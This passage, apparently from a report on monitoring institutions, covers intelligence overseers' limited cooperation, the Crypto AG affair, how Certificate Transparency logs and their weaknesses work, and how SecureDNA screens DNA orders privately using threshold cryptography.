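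The same ruling contains the best evidence that the sharing was supervised. The judges saw no danger of an area free from all oversight. The government had told the committee how the operation worked and how many selectors the BND had rejected, and Graulich had answered the committee's questionnaire. The judges added that the US Congress has its own committees to oversee the NSA. However, each country's overseers were watching only their own side, and few of them had much reason to worry about the French minister.

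Some European overseers have real powers. The Danish one can order the security service to delete a person's data, and under a 2017 law the Dutch one can make binding decisions on complaints. But overseers often leave such powers unused. interface's *Governance of data purchases by European intelligence agencies* reports that most of the oversight bodies it surveyed could inspect the sharing of data with partners, but none had inspected transfers of data bought from commercial sellers. Privacy International, which worked with 40 organizations in 42 countries, found "alarming weaknesses" in the oversight of intelligence sharing. It campaigns against surveillance and so is likely to look for failures, but overseers themselves describe many of the same obstacles.

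### Crypto AG

Unlike agencies in an alliance, governments that bought cipher machines from Crypto AG in Zug, Switzerland, did not know they were sharing their secrets. More than 100 countries bought the machines, which scramble messages so that only someone with the right key should be able to read them. The company exploited Switzerland's neutrality, but the CIA and the BND secretly owned it and could read what the machines encrypted, according to Swissinfo.

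A government that chose its own keys, changed them every day and locked them in a safe gained little protection from an opponent who knew about a weakness in the machine itself. The weakness was a common-cause failure, like the faulty test kit in the lake example, except that the owners of Crypto AG knew about it and wanted to preserve it. This capture through equipment resembles the method of the American technicians who allegedly hid antennas in UNSCOM's relay stations, though they targeted one organization in one country.

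The Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 who was behind the company and could have warned its customers. Instead, it used this knowledge to decrypt foreign communications itself. Philippe Bauer, a member of the parliamentary delegation that investigated the affair, called this a service to the country and cited a hostage case in Libya in which Switzerland had benefited. The service therefore had a reason to keep quiet, and its silence was a form of collusion with the Americans and Germans, regardless of any formal agreement.

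The Swiss government did not learn of the arrangement until late 2019, some 26 years after its intelligence service did. During that time, the authorities responsible for controlling the service depended on it to tell them. The delegation's report (GPDel (2020)) says that even then the service played down the importance of the case. SecurityWeek reports that the delegation nevertheless held the government partly responsible, because Crypto AG had exported "vulnerable" machines for years.

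Independent monitors could repeat the customers' mistake by all protecting their data with one supplier's product. Whoever controlled the supplier could read the monitors' findings early and learn which sites were under suspicion, even if they couldn't falsify them. Using several suppliers would limit the damage. Publishing the products' designs so that outside experts could look for weaknesses would help even more.

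### What overseers may tell one another

In a project that began in 2015, the five European overseers each investigated how their own country's services exchanged data on foreign terrorist fighters. They wanted to compare the two sides of an exchange as far as their laws allowed. They worked at about the same time and met regularly to compare methods, legal rules and conclusions, but exchanged no classified information. None had an explicit legal basis for sharing data with another overseer. They could not even discuss some things that all of them already knew, such as the contents of agreements between their services, and information that was public in one country could be confidential in another.

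The five bodies proposed that overseers should at least be able to discuss the agreements between the services they oversee. After that, they could share whatever the services had already shared with each other. The Norwegian and Dutch overseers in the earlier example could then put their halves together. Every extra reader makes a leak more likely, but the secret would not go to a new country, only to the officials who check a foreign service that already has it. The five bodies did not ask to set national secrecy laws aside.

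The Belgian overseer, Committee R/I, says the group took the name Intelligence Oversight Working Group in December 2019, and that two Swedish bodies joined in 2022 and a Canadian one in November 2025. With Britain, it now has nine members from eight countries. Its new charter (Intelligence Oversight Working Group, 2025) commits them to sharing knowledge, methods and information within the limits of national law. But the charter also says that it is not legally binding and that what members share may depend on agreements between the intelligence services they oversee.

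The Five Eyes countries have a similar body. Its members hold security clearances and meet partly in classified sessions, so they can speak more freely than the Europeans could in 2018. But the original charter of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council (2024) is also not binding and lets the agencies' agreements determine how much the overseers may share. It placed the council's secretariat in the office of an American inspector general, but at a meeting in London in October 2025 the council agreed to rotate the secretariat among its members. At the same meeting, the British and Australian overseers presented a case that concerned them both, and the council discussed how the law limits sharing information abroad.

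These limits let the agencies restrict their own overseers without threatening or bribing anyone. If two agencies agree that their exchanges are confidential, their overseers may be unable to compare findings. By June 2026 the overseers had better contacts but few new powers. CTIVD (2026), the Dutch overseer, said that regular contact helped it learn about other countries' laws and methods, but that there was still no legal basis for joint oversight with foreign counterparts.

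The strongest challenge to the third party rule has come from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld the rule in 2016. In a later judgment on the BND's surveillance of foreigners, the court held that the rule must not obstruct oversight and required overseers to have their own budget and control over their own staff (Federal Constitutional Court, 2020). A German court cannot order the NSA to consent, but the German government can refuse to sign an agreement that treats its overseer as a third party. In July 2026 the government circulated a 707-page draft of a new intelligence law. Reporter ohne Grenzen (2026), the German section of Reporters Without Borders, complained that it had only ten days to comment.

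## Public logs that let strangers check web certificates

Certificate Transparency is a worldwide system of public logs that record the certificates used to identify websites. Anyone can examine these certificates because they contain no secrets, whereas intelligence overseers can rarely compare findings because most of what they examine is secret. The system's designers wanted it to work even if nobody trusted the people running the logs.

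### Any authority can vouch for any site

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser must check that it has reached the bank and not somebody intercepting the connection. The site sends a certificate, a digital document that links the site's name to an encryption key. A certificate authority, an organization that browsers trust to check who controls a site, has signed the certificate.

Any of these authorities can issue a certificate for any site. Even if a bank chooses a careful authority, its customers' browsers will also accept a certificate for its site from a careless one it has never dealt with. There are hundreds of top-level authorities, each a single point of failure, according to *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026). If 200 authorities each had a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would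 be about 18 per cent. Adding certificate authorities makes the web less safe because an attacker needs only one of them, whereas adding laboratories made the polluted lake safer.

In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Anyone who held one and could intercept a victim's traffic could impersonate the real site without triggering a browser warning. According to Cloudflare, an American company that carries traffic for many websites, the breach prompted the creation of Certificate Transparency (*Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1*, 2025).

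### From application to public record

Three Google engineers, Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, set out how the system works:

1. A bank applies to an authority for a certificate. The authority prepares a draft that browsers will not accept and sends it to several logs.
2. Each log immediately returns a signed promise to publish the certificate within a fixed time, traditionally 24 hours.
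3. The authority puts the promises into the final certificate and signs it.
4. When a customer visits the site, the browser checks the signatures on the promises. It doesn't contact the logs, so the check causes no delay.
5. Anyone may download the logs' new entries and search them for particular names. People who do this are called monitors, and many site owners pay a company to do it for them.

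Chrome, Google's browser, requires promises from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and from three for one valid for longer. At least two different operators must run these logs. This works like a small threshold scheme, in which a minimum number of parties must take part before anything happens. Since 15 March 2026, new public certificates can last at most 200 days, according to *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists*, so few of them need a third promise.

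The logs do not show which certificates are false, because false and genuine ones both carry a real authority's signature. Only the bank knows which certificates it applied for, so it can spot a false one, and it has a reason to look.

### How a log proves that it has deleted nothing

Authorities issue tens of millions of certificates a day, so few people can keep a full copy of every log. A Merkle tree lets them check a log without a full copy. It relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from any piece of data. The logs' hashes are 32 bytes long, and nobody knows how to find two different pieces of data with the same hash.

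Suppose a log contains four certificates. The log's computer calculates a hash for each of them (*a*, *b*, *c* and *d*), then hashes these in pairs, and finally hashes the two results together:

```
          root
         /    \
        g      h
       / \    / \
      a   b  c   d
```

The operator signs the root together with the date and the number of entries to produce a signed tree head. Changing any certificate would change the hashes above it, including the root.

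To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator supplies only *d* and *g*. The person checking calculates *c* from the certificate, combines it with *d* to get *h*, and combines *g* with *h*. If the result matches the signed root, the certificate is in the log. The proof needs two hashes for a tree of four entries, and one more each time the tree doubles. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, 30 hashes are enough for a log with a billion entries, and they total less than a kilobyte.

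A consistency proof shows that a newer tree still contains everything in an older one. Suppose the log grows from four entries to eight. The new root should be the hash of the old root combined with *l*, the hash that covers the four new entries. The operator supplies *l*, and anyone who kept the old root can check the result. If the operator has deleted the second certificate, the left half of the tree has changed, and the operator cannot find any *l* that combines with the old root to produce the new one. For a billion entries, the proof needs at most 31 hashes. It works only if somebody outside the log has kept an earlier root.

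### Different histories for different people

Consistency proofs cannot stop an operator from keeping two trees. Suppose a government controls a log and wants to read one dissident's email. In an attack called a split view, the operator shows the dissident a tree that contains a false certificate for the email company, and shows everyone else, including the company, a tree without it. Both trees pass every consistency check because the operator only adds entries to each one and never changes or removes them.

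The dissident and the company can catch the operator by comparing tree heads. Both tree heads carry the log's signature, so if they have the same number of entries but different roots, they prove that the operator cheated. If the numbers differ, the two can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator can't produce. But the operator can pretend that the server is down, so a missing proof is weaker evidence. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) recommends that everyone who hears of such a case try to confirm it independently. It also considers an attack on a whole country. If everyone there sees the same false tree, their tree heads will match, so they need to hear from someone abroad.

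Laurie and colleagues wrote that everyone using the logs should "gossip", or exchange tree heads, but left the method for a later document. Researchers have since proposed several methods. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018), for example, proposes that network equipment such as routers collect the tree heads that pass through it. In 2026, Treitz still describes gossip as an academic proposal. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a Google program that regularly checks whether logs are available and consistent. However, that program can examine only the trees that operators show to Google.

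A dishonest operator can sign a promise to publish a certificate and then never publish it, which is easier than keeping two trees. This works because, as Treitz found, no major browser requires proof that a log contains a certificate. Since there is only one tree, all the tree heads match and gossip detects no problem. The evidence is the broken promise, which is in the false certificate on the victim's computer.

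Chrome checks a small sample of the logs' promises through Google's servers, because asking the logs directly for proof would reveal to their operators which sites people visit. In reply to Lehmkuhl's *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* (2024), Chrome's engineers said they sampled about one connection in 10,000. By default, a browser can send at most three full reports in its lifetime. The checks have caught logs breaking their promises, but Joe DeBlasio, one of the engineers, said they were not "an effective tool against a targeted attack".

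At that rate, an attacker who uses a false certificate on 100 connections has about a 1 per cent chance of being sampled. On 100,000 connections the attacker would almost certainly be sampled, though someone who can intercept a victim's traffic might also block the report. Firefox and Safari do no such sampling, and Chrome does none for people who have switched off its Safe Browsing protection, as DeBlasio confirmed in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*

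Treitz used proof software to test whether the system can always identify who is to blame for a false certificate. The system can do so if both the logs and the monitor are honest, but if the logs are dishonest, it may identify nobody. Checking the promises that browsers receive removes the need for honest logs, but gossip does not. This result applies only to certificates that reach an honest auditor, and Chrome sends very few, so people still have to trust the logs for most connections.

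### Who would have to collude

To use a false certificate on Chrome users without it becoming public, an attacker needs an authority's signature, which a bribe or break-in could provide. The attacker also needs promises from logs with at least two operators, all of whom must then hide the certificate. If even one log publishes it, anyone can find it. Treitz counts seven log operators that Chrome trusts and eight that Safari trusts, and a dishonest authority may use whichever it can corrupt.

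The authority and the two operators do not have to be three separate companies. Valsorda (2026), in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, found that DigiCert, a large authority, got its promises from its own logs and Google's, and that Sectigo, another large authority, used its own log and one of Google's. If either turned dishonest, it would need only one accomplice. Let's Encrypt was the only authority that spread its certificates evenly among the available logs.

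Google has more roles in this system than anyone else. It makes Chrome, issues certificates, runs logs and operates the server that checks whether logs have published the certificates they promised to. There is no evidence that Google has abused this position, and if a company were caught hiding a certificate, its signed promise to publish it would be evidence against it. But Google, DigiCert and Cloudflare, which also runs logs, are all American companies, so the US government could put legal pressure on all three.

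### Symantec and 1.1.1.1

Symantec was once a leading certificate authority. Outsiders checking the logs found several certificates that it should never have issued, and browser makers eventually stopped trusting its certificates. Treitz cites the case as a success for Certificate Transparency. The outsiders did not need Symantec's permission or access to its records, and the signature on the certificates identified Symantec as the issuer.

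In a later case the false certificates were just as public, but nobody acted on them for a year and a half. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the internet address of a Cloudflare service that looks up websites' addresses for millions of devices. Someone who impersonated the service could see which sites people looked up and send them to the wrong ones.

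The certificates were in the logs, and Cloudflare runs both a log and a service that alerts customers to certificates they didn't request. But that service did not send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. It also produced more alerts about Cloudflare's own sites than staff could review, so they had not turned alerts on for every site.

A Hacker News post raised the matter on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare's staff mishandled two private reports over the next two days, and opened an investigation only after a report appeared on a public mailing list on 3 September. The same day, Zhang (2025) pointed out in *Incident Report* that three of the certificates were still valid. Microsoft blocked the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare contacted it, and Fina had cancelled them all by the next morning. Fina said it had issued them for internal tests and entered the wrong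 address. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them.

1.1.1.1 is one of the best-known addresses on the internet, so a false certificate for a small charity or a local newspaper could probably go unnoticed for longer. No one had to collude or hide anything for the 1.1.1.1 case to be missed, because the party with the most reason to check did not do so properly.

The case also exposed a gap in what the logs cover. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's products did not. Most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 do not require certificates to be logged, so Fina's certificates could have worked in some of them without appearing in any log. For this reason, Cloudflare called the discovery lucky.

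### The browser makers' power

Certificate Transparency spreads the first three of the five monitoring functions widely. Anyone can submit a certificate, several operators hold the data, and anyone can analyse it. But a few browser makers do most of the judging and acting. A site owner can complain about a false certificate, but only a browser maker can stop its browser from trusting the authority that issued it.

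Chrome and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used this power against Entrust, an authority whose compliance with security standards had worried them. They decided to stop trusting certificates it issued after November 2024. Cloudflare reports that Entrust then turned to another authority, SSL.com, to keep supplying its customers. Browser makers can exclude logs too. Apple requires logs to be available 99 per cent of the time and bans them from presenting conflicting views, but it may reject or retire any log at its discretion.

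This power is the main reason the logs cover so many certificates. Authorities log their certificates because customers won't buy ones that browsers reject. The CTBTO also sets a target for its stations' availability, but it could not make Russia's stations transmit after the explosion in 2019. If a log stopped responding in the same way, browser makers might remove it from their lists, and authorities would then stop using it.

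Google has used its position to make its own logs indispensable. Until April 2022, Chrome required every certificate to carry a promise from a Google log. Hardenize's *Chrome removes One Google Log requirement from CT policy* says that dropping the rule meant Google's logs were no longer a single point of failure, "at least in theory". According to Valsorda's figures, many large authorities still relied on them four years later.

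Other software makers also depend on Google's decisions. Firefox and Android can base their lists of trusted logs on Chrome's, according to DeBlasio. He said a problem with the list made Android apps from McDonald's, UPS and several banks crash on launch, affecting tens of millions of users. Apple keeps a separate list. In December 2025, Barks asked why Apple had left out two new DigiCert logs (*Why didn't apple trust Wyvern2027h1 and sphinx2027h1 ctlog?*). Separate lists make it harder for one company to control which logs survive, but most sites need to work in every major browser, so Apple and Google each have something close to a veto.

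An excluded authority has no tribunal like the one José Bustani appealed to, and Google competes with some of the authorities it judges. The best safeguard is that much of the evidence is public. An authority that Google treated unfairly could point to rivals' certificates with the same faults, though it could not force Google to reverse its decision.

### Rules and log designs in 2026

Chrome and Apple now accept two kinds of log. Operators of the older kind may take up to 24 hours to publish a certificate. Operators of the newer "static" kind have one minute, and monitors read these logs by downloading files instead of sending queries to a server.

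Chrome began accepting static logs in March 2025 on condition that each certificate also carried a promise from an older type of log. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, explained that Chrome set this condition because the new programs might all fail at once and some monitors could not yet read the new logs. Chrome had dropped the condition by June 2026, but Apple still had a similar one in April 2026. Let's Encrypt began to prefer static logs in March 2026.

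Google now requires the authorities that Chrome trusts to log all their public certificates, and DigiCert began doing so on 1 June 2026. Previously, authorities could issue unlogged certificates, though Chrome would reject them. The new rule would not have covered Fina, because Chrome didn't trust it.

Google deliberately left one gap. Chrome stops requiring promises from logs if its list of logs hasn't been updated for 70 days, because it might otherwise reject genuine certificates that relied on newer logs. People with neglected computers therefore lose the protection, and so might anyone whose government can block updates for that long.

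Google plans to replace the promises with a design that builds the log into the certificate. In Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026), an authority puts perhaps millions of certificates into a Merkle tree and signs the root once. Each site then sends browsers a short proof that its certificate is in the tree. This is mainly meant to save space, because quantum-resistant signatures are large. It would also deal with the broken promise, since a certificate outside the tree would have no proof. An authority could still try to show different trees to different people, so outsiders would have to confirm that they had all seen the same one.

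Google intends to start issuing these certificates publicly in early 2027, with help from existing log operators that had a log Chrome accepted before 1 February 2026. Other authorities could apply from the third quarter of 2027, under admission rules that Google has not finished writing.

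## Structured transparency and the screening of DNA orders

Public logs work for web certificates because the certificates contain no secrets. Companies that make synthetic DNA should check whether an order contains part of a dangerous virus, but this is harder to do openly because the order may be a customer's trade secret and a detailed list of dangerous sequences could help somebody cause harm. SecureDNA, a free screening system from a Swiss foundation, compares orders with such a list without revealing either to the people who hold the other. It is a working example of structured transparency, which means releasing only the agreed facts.

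### Four problems with sharing information

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask et al., 2020, revised 2024) traces many disputes over sharing information to the "copy problem". Once somebody has a copy of information, the sender can no longer control how they use it. Three related problems make it worse.

Suppose the three towns on the lake ask to see a factory's purchase ledger to find out whether it has bought the banned solvent. The copy problem is that a town clerk could sell the ledger to a rival factory. The bundling problem is that the owner cannot show he bought no solvent without revealing everything he did buy, which would give away his recipes. The edit problem is that he could delete the solvent from the ledger before handing it over, and the towns would not know.

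The towns might therefore hire an accountant to examine every factory's ledger in confidence. She would then know more about the local factories than anyone else, and somebody would have to make sure she didn't misuse that knowledge. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive enforcement problem.

They group the technical remedies into five capabilities, which *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) defines in much the same way.

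| Capability | Meaning | At the lake |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without being able to read it | A computer searches the encrypted ledger for the solvent |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the answer to the rest of the information | The towns get only a yes or a no, which reveals no recipes |
| Input verification | The recipient can check where the information came from | Suppliers sign and number their invoices, so the owner cannot secretly change or remove one |
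| Output verification | The recipient can check that the agreed calculation ran correctly | The answer comes with proof that the computer searched every invoice |
| Flow governance | Everyone with a stake in the information has a guarantee that others will use it only as agreed | Nobody can change the question unless two of the three towns agree |

Trask and colleagues accept that the copy problem has no solution. Once a town learns that the factory bought solvent, it can tell anyone it likes. The remedies reduce the amount of information that can be copied. They also work equally well for bad purposes. If the towns wanted to know which workers had bought a banned newspaper, they could use the same encrypted search to find out, without seeing the workers' other purchases.

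### Limits on what people may ask

Output privacy is easy to lose if the towns can keep asking questions. A thousand yes-or-no answers about different chemicals would reveal most of the factory's recipes. *Security without Dystopia*, an essay by the technology researcher Eric Drexler, describes several controls that deal with this. Drexler also suggested the name "structured transparency".

The most direct control is a query budget, a limit on the number of questions. With ten questions a year, a town could follow up a suspicion but could not reconstruct the ledger. The towns could also filter the questions, allowing those about solvents but not those about wages. Time windows restrict when people can see information. Investigators might have access to only the last three months of invoices, or a secret might stay sealed for a few years before a review can examine it. With revocable permissions,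 a town that leaked an answer could lose its right to ask. For the most sensitive requests, Drexler suggests "multi-key" approval, in which several parties must use their keys before anyone gets access.

Arms control already uses some of these ideas without encryption. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors visit missile sites, but limited how often they could come and what they could see. Drexler admits that large systems would be complex and have more ways to fail, and that people would have to trust them. A query budget, for example, works only if whoever counts the queries is honest.

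### How five people can share a key

Multi-key approval needs a way for several people to hold one key. Adi Shamir, a cryptographer who later helped write the paper on SecureDNA, published a method in 1979. It is a threshold scheme, like Chrome's requirement for promises from at least two logs. Here is how to divide a key among five people so that any three can use it:

1. Treat the key as a number, such as 7.
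2. Choose two more numbers at random, such as 3 and 2, and use all three to define a curve: *y* = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*². The curve crosses the vertical axis at 7.
3. Give each person the height of the curve at a different point. At *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the heights are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72.
4. Destroy the key and the two random numbers.

Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three people can work out where it crosses the axis. The first three can calculate this as (3 × 12) − (3 × 21) + 34 = 7. Other groups of three use different multipliers.

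Two people cannot work out the key, because they can draw a suitable curve through their points for any key they guess. If the first two guess 9, for instance, the curve *y* = 9 + 3*x*² passes through both their points. In this small example, they could still work out that the key was odd if they knew that all the numbers in the curve's equation were whole. Real systems prevent this by using arithmetic in which numbers wrap round, like hours on a clock, after reaching a very large prime number. Two shares then leave every possible key equally likely.

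But if three people put the key back together, one of them could keep it. They can avoid this by each using their own share and combining only the results. Suppose they want to raise 8 to the power of the secret key. The first person calculates 8 to the power of 36 (3 × 12), the second 8 to the power of −63, and the third 8 to the power of 34. Multiplying powers of the same number adds the exponents, and 36 − 63 + 34 = 7, so the product of their results is 8⁷. With numbers as large as those in real systems, nobody can work back from the result to the key.

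With a threshold of three out of five, a thief needs three shares, and the system keeps working if two people are ill. Raising the threshold to four would make theft harder, but two absences would then stop the system.

### How SecureDNA compares two secrets

A DNA sequence is a string written in four chemical letters. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) explains how SecureDNA checks a sequence against its list of hazards. The steps below use the same small numbers as before.

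1. Software on the DNA provider's computer cuts the sequence into short overlapping pieces and turns each piece into a number, such as 2.
2. The software disguises the number by raising it to a random power. If the power is 3, the disguised number is 8.
3. The software sends the 8 to three of five key servers, each of which has one share of a secret key. Their combined replies give 8⁷.
4. The software removes the disguise by taking the cube root. Since 8 is 2³, the cube root of 8⁷ is 2⁷, or 128.
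5. The software sends 128 to a database server, which has a table of hazards that SecureDNA has already converted with the same key. If 128 is in the table, the piece matches a hazard.

The operator of the key servers sees only the 8, which could be a disguised version of any piece. The database operator sees the 128 but does not have the key, so they cannot tell which piece of DNA it represents. They could try converting every possible piece until one gave 128, but they would need the key servers for each conversion, and those servers limit the number of requests. This limit, a query budget in Drexler's terms, also makes it harder for a dishonest provider to discover what is on the list.

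The database's operator learns how long an order is and may notice that two customers have ordered the same piece. If a piece matches an entry in the table, the operator can see which entry. The provider sees the whole order because it has to make the DNA. SecureDNA keeps the order secret from everyone except this company, which the customer has already chosen to trust.

The database server replies with "accepted", "alert" or "denied". The reply is only advice for a company that makes DNA for customers, but it is final on a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. The server sends a signed, dated receipt with each reply, showing how many pieces it checked and which version of the list it used.

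SecureDNA can also replace the key and the shares regularly, for example every two weeks. A thief who stole one share in January and two more in March could not combine them.

### Who controls the parts

Five key servers provide much better protection if five different organizations run them. In an early plan, SecureDNA imagined machines "representing the independent parties" in vaults that nobody could open without the cooperation of outside organizations. Baum and colleagues describe a less independent arrangement, in which SecureDNA operated both the key servers and the database. Their prototype had only three key servers, all rented from Amazon.

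In that arrangement, splitting the key protects it from an attacker who breaks into one or two machines, but not from SecureDNA's own management or a court that orders management to hand it over. A failure at Amazon could also stop all three servers at once. Even if the servers had separate owners, three of them could still be captured, and the odds would depend on how much the owners had in common.

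Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, studied a later version. They describe a network of "independent authorities", but they also call the SecureDNA Foundation the system's "singular root of trust". According to them, the foundation generates the secret key, releases the software and creates the master certificates that all other participants depend on. Baum and colleagues had said that in the finished system the servers would generate their shares together, so the whole key would never exist on any machine. If the foundation instead generates the key on one machine, everyone has to trust the foundation to delete its copy.

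A single organization also controls the list of hazards. SecureDNA's staff watch for news of dangerous organisms and for changes to government control lists, and add new entries. The system's designers wanted scientists to be able to add newly discovered threats without telling the staff who run the servers, but they put this off until outsiders had tested the system thoroughly. Even then, one approved curator would know about each addition.

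SecureDNA spreads the power to grant exemptions more widely. Suppose a laboratory needs DNA from a dangerous strain of bird flu to develop a vaccine for poultry. Its local biosafety officer can approve an exemption, which the researchers then submit with their order. They must prove their identity with a hardware key or a one-time code, and the system notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact. The officer gets this authority from a national biosafety body, which gets its own authority from the foundation.

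| Task | Who does it | Is it divided? |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the order | The DNA provider | No, but no other organization can read it |
| Holding the secret key | Several key servers | Between machines, but in 2024 SecureDNA ran them all |
| Deciding what is a hazard | SecureDNA's staff, who draw partly on government lists | Only where they follow a government's list |
| Granting exemptions | Local biosafety officers | Among many officers, each of whom can approve alone |
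| Issuing software and master certificates | The SecureDNA Foundation | No |
| Refusing to make the DNA | The provider, or the benchtop machine | Each provider makes its own decision |

SecureDNA's list follows several governments' rules. Each entry is labelled by region, so that a provider in China and one in Germany can each comply with local law. SecureDNA's staff decide what to include beyond the entries on government lists.

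The project has tried to prevent its funders from controlling it. They include the American foundation Open Philanthropy and an anonymous donor from mainland China, and the project used no government money, to "preserve international neutrality". Its designers came from Chinese, American, Danish and Israeli institutions, among others. This mixture may persuade more countries to trust the design, but it doesn't give any of them control of a key server. A free service that depends on donations can also run short of money if a few donors stop giving.

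### Speed and false alarms

The encryption does not slow ordering down much. Baum and colleagues found that checking a typical order took less time than loading most web pages. Their prototype could screen 10 billion base pairs (letters of DNA) in a year on rented computers costing about $8,000. They estimated that $50,000 worth of hardware would be enough to screen all the DNA synthesized worldwide for the next five years.

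SecureDNA's false alarms were measured on real orders from providers in the United States, Europe and China, with more than 150,000 sequences and 67 million base pairs in total. SecureDNA denied 0.41 per cent of the genes, or about one in 250. It flagged another 0.91 per cent but would have let them through. The resulting estimate was that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would initially be denied.

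SecureDNA's developers report no "random" false alarms, because every gene that the system denied came from an organism closely related to the hazard it matched. This definition of a false alarm is narrow. Of the genes that matched a hazard, excluding common laboratory sequences, 18 per cent came from close relatives of a listed virus and were denied. The developers note that nearly all these relatives also cause disease, and that laboratories should already have permission to work with them. But a scientist with a legitimate project who has to wait for an exemption would probably regard the denial as a false alarm. The developers also did the checking themselves, and two of them are named as inventors on a related patent application.

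A low rate of false alarms does not show that the system catches dangerous orders, since a system that accepted every order would have no false alarms. Baum and colleagues tested the system with sequences from every species on the American, European and Australia Group control lists. (The Australia Group is a set of countries that coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological materials.) They say the test was meant to verify that the system detected all the hazards, but they do not publish a miss rate alongside the false-alarm figures, and providers need both.

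### Deciding what counts as a threat

SecureDNA's encryption can ensure that a provider applies a list, but it cannot determine what belongs on the list. Asimov Press, a science publisher, points out that listing every gene from regulated organisms would flag many harmless ones, such as those for some of the proteins that help cells produce energy, and that many regulated toxins also have medical uses. Experts can reasonably disagree about what to include, because a longer list means more work for companies and more delay for honest customers, while a shorter one is more likely to leave out something dangerous.

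People can dispute particular entries on a public list, but an encrypted list is harder to audit. If SecureDNA's staff wrongly included a common laboratory gene, customers would soon complain that their orders had been denied. If they left out a dangerous virus, nobody would be refused unexpectedly, so nobody would complain. A bank has a strong reason to search Certificate Transparency logs for false certificates in its name, but customers have no similar reason to look for viruses missing from SecureDNA's list.

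Sherman and colleagues' review shows how difficult an audit can be even when much of the code is public. SecureDNA has published the software that providers and servers use to screen orders, but not the part that generates the database. The written descriptions were so incomplete that the reviewers had to work out several procedures from the code. They found a weakness in how machines identified themselves to one another, which SecureDNA fixed in version 1.1.0. SecureDNA's team then told them that the system's security also relied on automatic alerts and manual intervention. The published description did not mention these measures, which used code that the reviewers had not seen.

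The team also told the reviewers that keeping the list secret was not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. Baum and colleagues say the same about their own database, which contained only publicly known hazards at the time. This weakens the case for encrypting the list, since outside experts could check much more if SecureDNA published the names of those hazards. The reviewers still thought secrecy mattered. A few hazards may be newly discovered and not widely known, and the exact entries contain more detail than the name of a virus. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the names of the well-known organisms, show the exact entries to a few independent experts and keep only the new discoveries secret.

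Supporters of structured transparency propose a more general way to audit hidden data. Trask and colleagues argue that output verification lets an auditor check a calculation without seeing the information behind it. Normally, a tax inspector has to read a company's accounts to look for fraud, and becomes another person who could misuse them. With the right encryption, the inspector could run an agreed test for fraud, receive only the result and know that the test had run correctly. Similarly, an accountant at the lake would not need to know every factory's recipes. Bluemke and colleagues suggest that this could answer the question "who watches the watchers?"

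SecureDNA's signed receipts partly serve this purpose, because each one is evidence from an organization other than the DNA provider that a check took place on a particular date. By contrast, the DNA provider Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron "attests" on its website that it complies with American screening rules and promises to update the statement if that changes. The statement may be true, but a reader has to take the company's word for it.

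A receipt does not show that the list was complete or the reply correct. Baum and colleagues suggest putting copies of the database on three servers and accepting the majority's answer, which would protect against one corrupt server. But if all three use the same curator's list, they will all miss any virus it omits. An auditor could do better by submitting a set of known hazards under supervision and checking the replies, or by asking for proof that the encrypted table contained every item on a government's control list. These tests could detect a departure from an agreed list, but not a threat missing from the agreed list itself.

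Only other experts can correct that kind of mistake. Several scientific bodies could keep their own lists of hazards, and a provider could investigate an order if any of them objected to it. As with the three laboratories at the lake, this would catch more real hazards and produce more false alarms. It would also let several bodies decide what counts as a hazard, a decision SecureDNA has left largely to its own staff.

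### Which orders get screened

SecureDNA covers only the orders that a participating provider or machine submits to it. Many companies instead screen through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Five of the largest providers founded it in 2009 to agree on common practices, and it has grown to more than 40 members, according to Diggans (2025), in *Protecting DNA Data Storage*. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that members screen about 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis. This is high for a voluntary scheme, but well below the near-complete coverage that Bostrom's argument requires. A few large companies could account for most of the 80 per cent, so the share of providers that screen may be much lower.

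Screening DNA orders puts a provider at a disadvantage because it must pay staff to review suspicious orders, and customers who dislike the delay can go to a competitor that doesn't screen. Free screening software reduces the cost, but only a rule that applies to every provider removes the competitor's advantage.

The US government's first guidance, issued in 2010, was voluntary. It recommended that providers check their customers and the sequences they ordered, tell the FBI about suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. In April 2024 the White House science office (OSTP) announced its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which followed from President Biden's executive order on AI. Laboratories with federal funding for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it only from suppliers that followed the framework.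 According to a forum summary, *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, suppliers would declare their own compliance.

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to revise or replace this framework. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* presents the order as a step towards stricter rules, because it asked for a way to enforce them. In September 2026 ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the American health department's preparedness office, still said it would be updated when the new framework was available.

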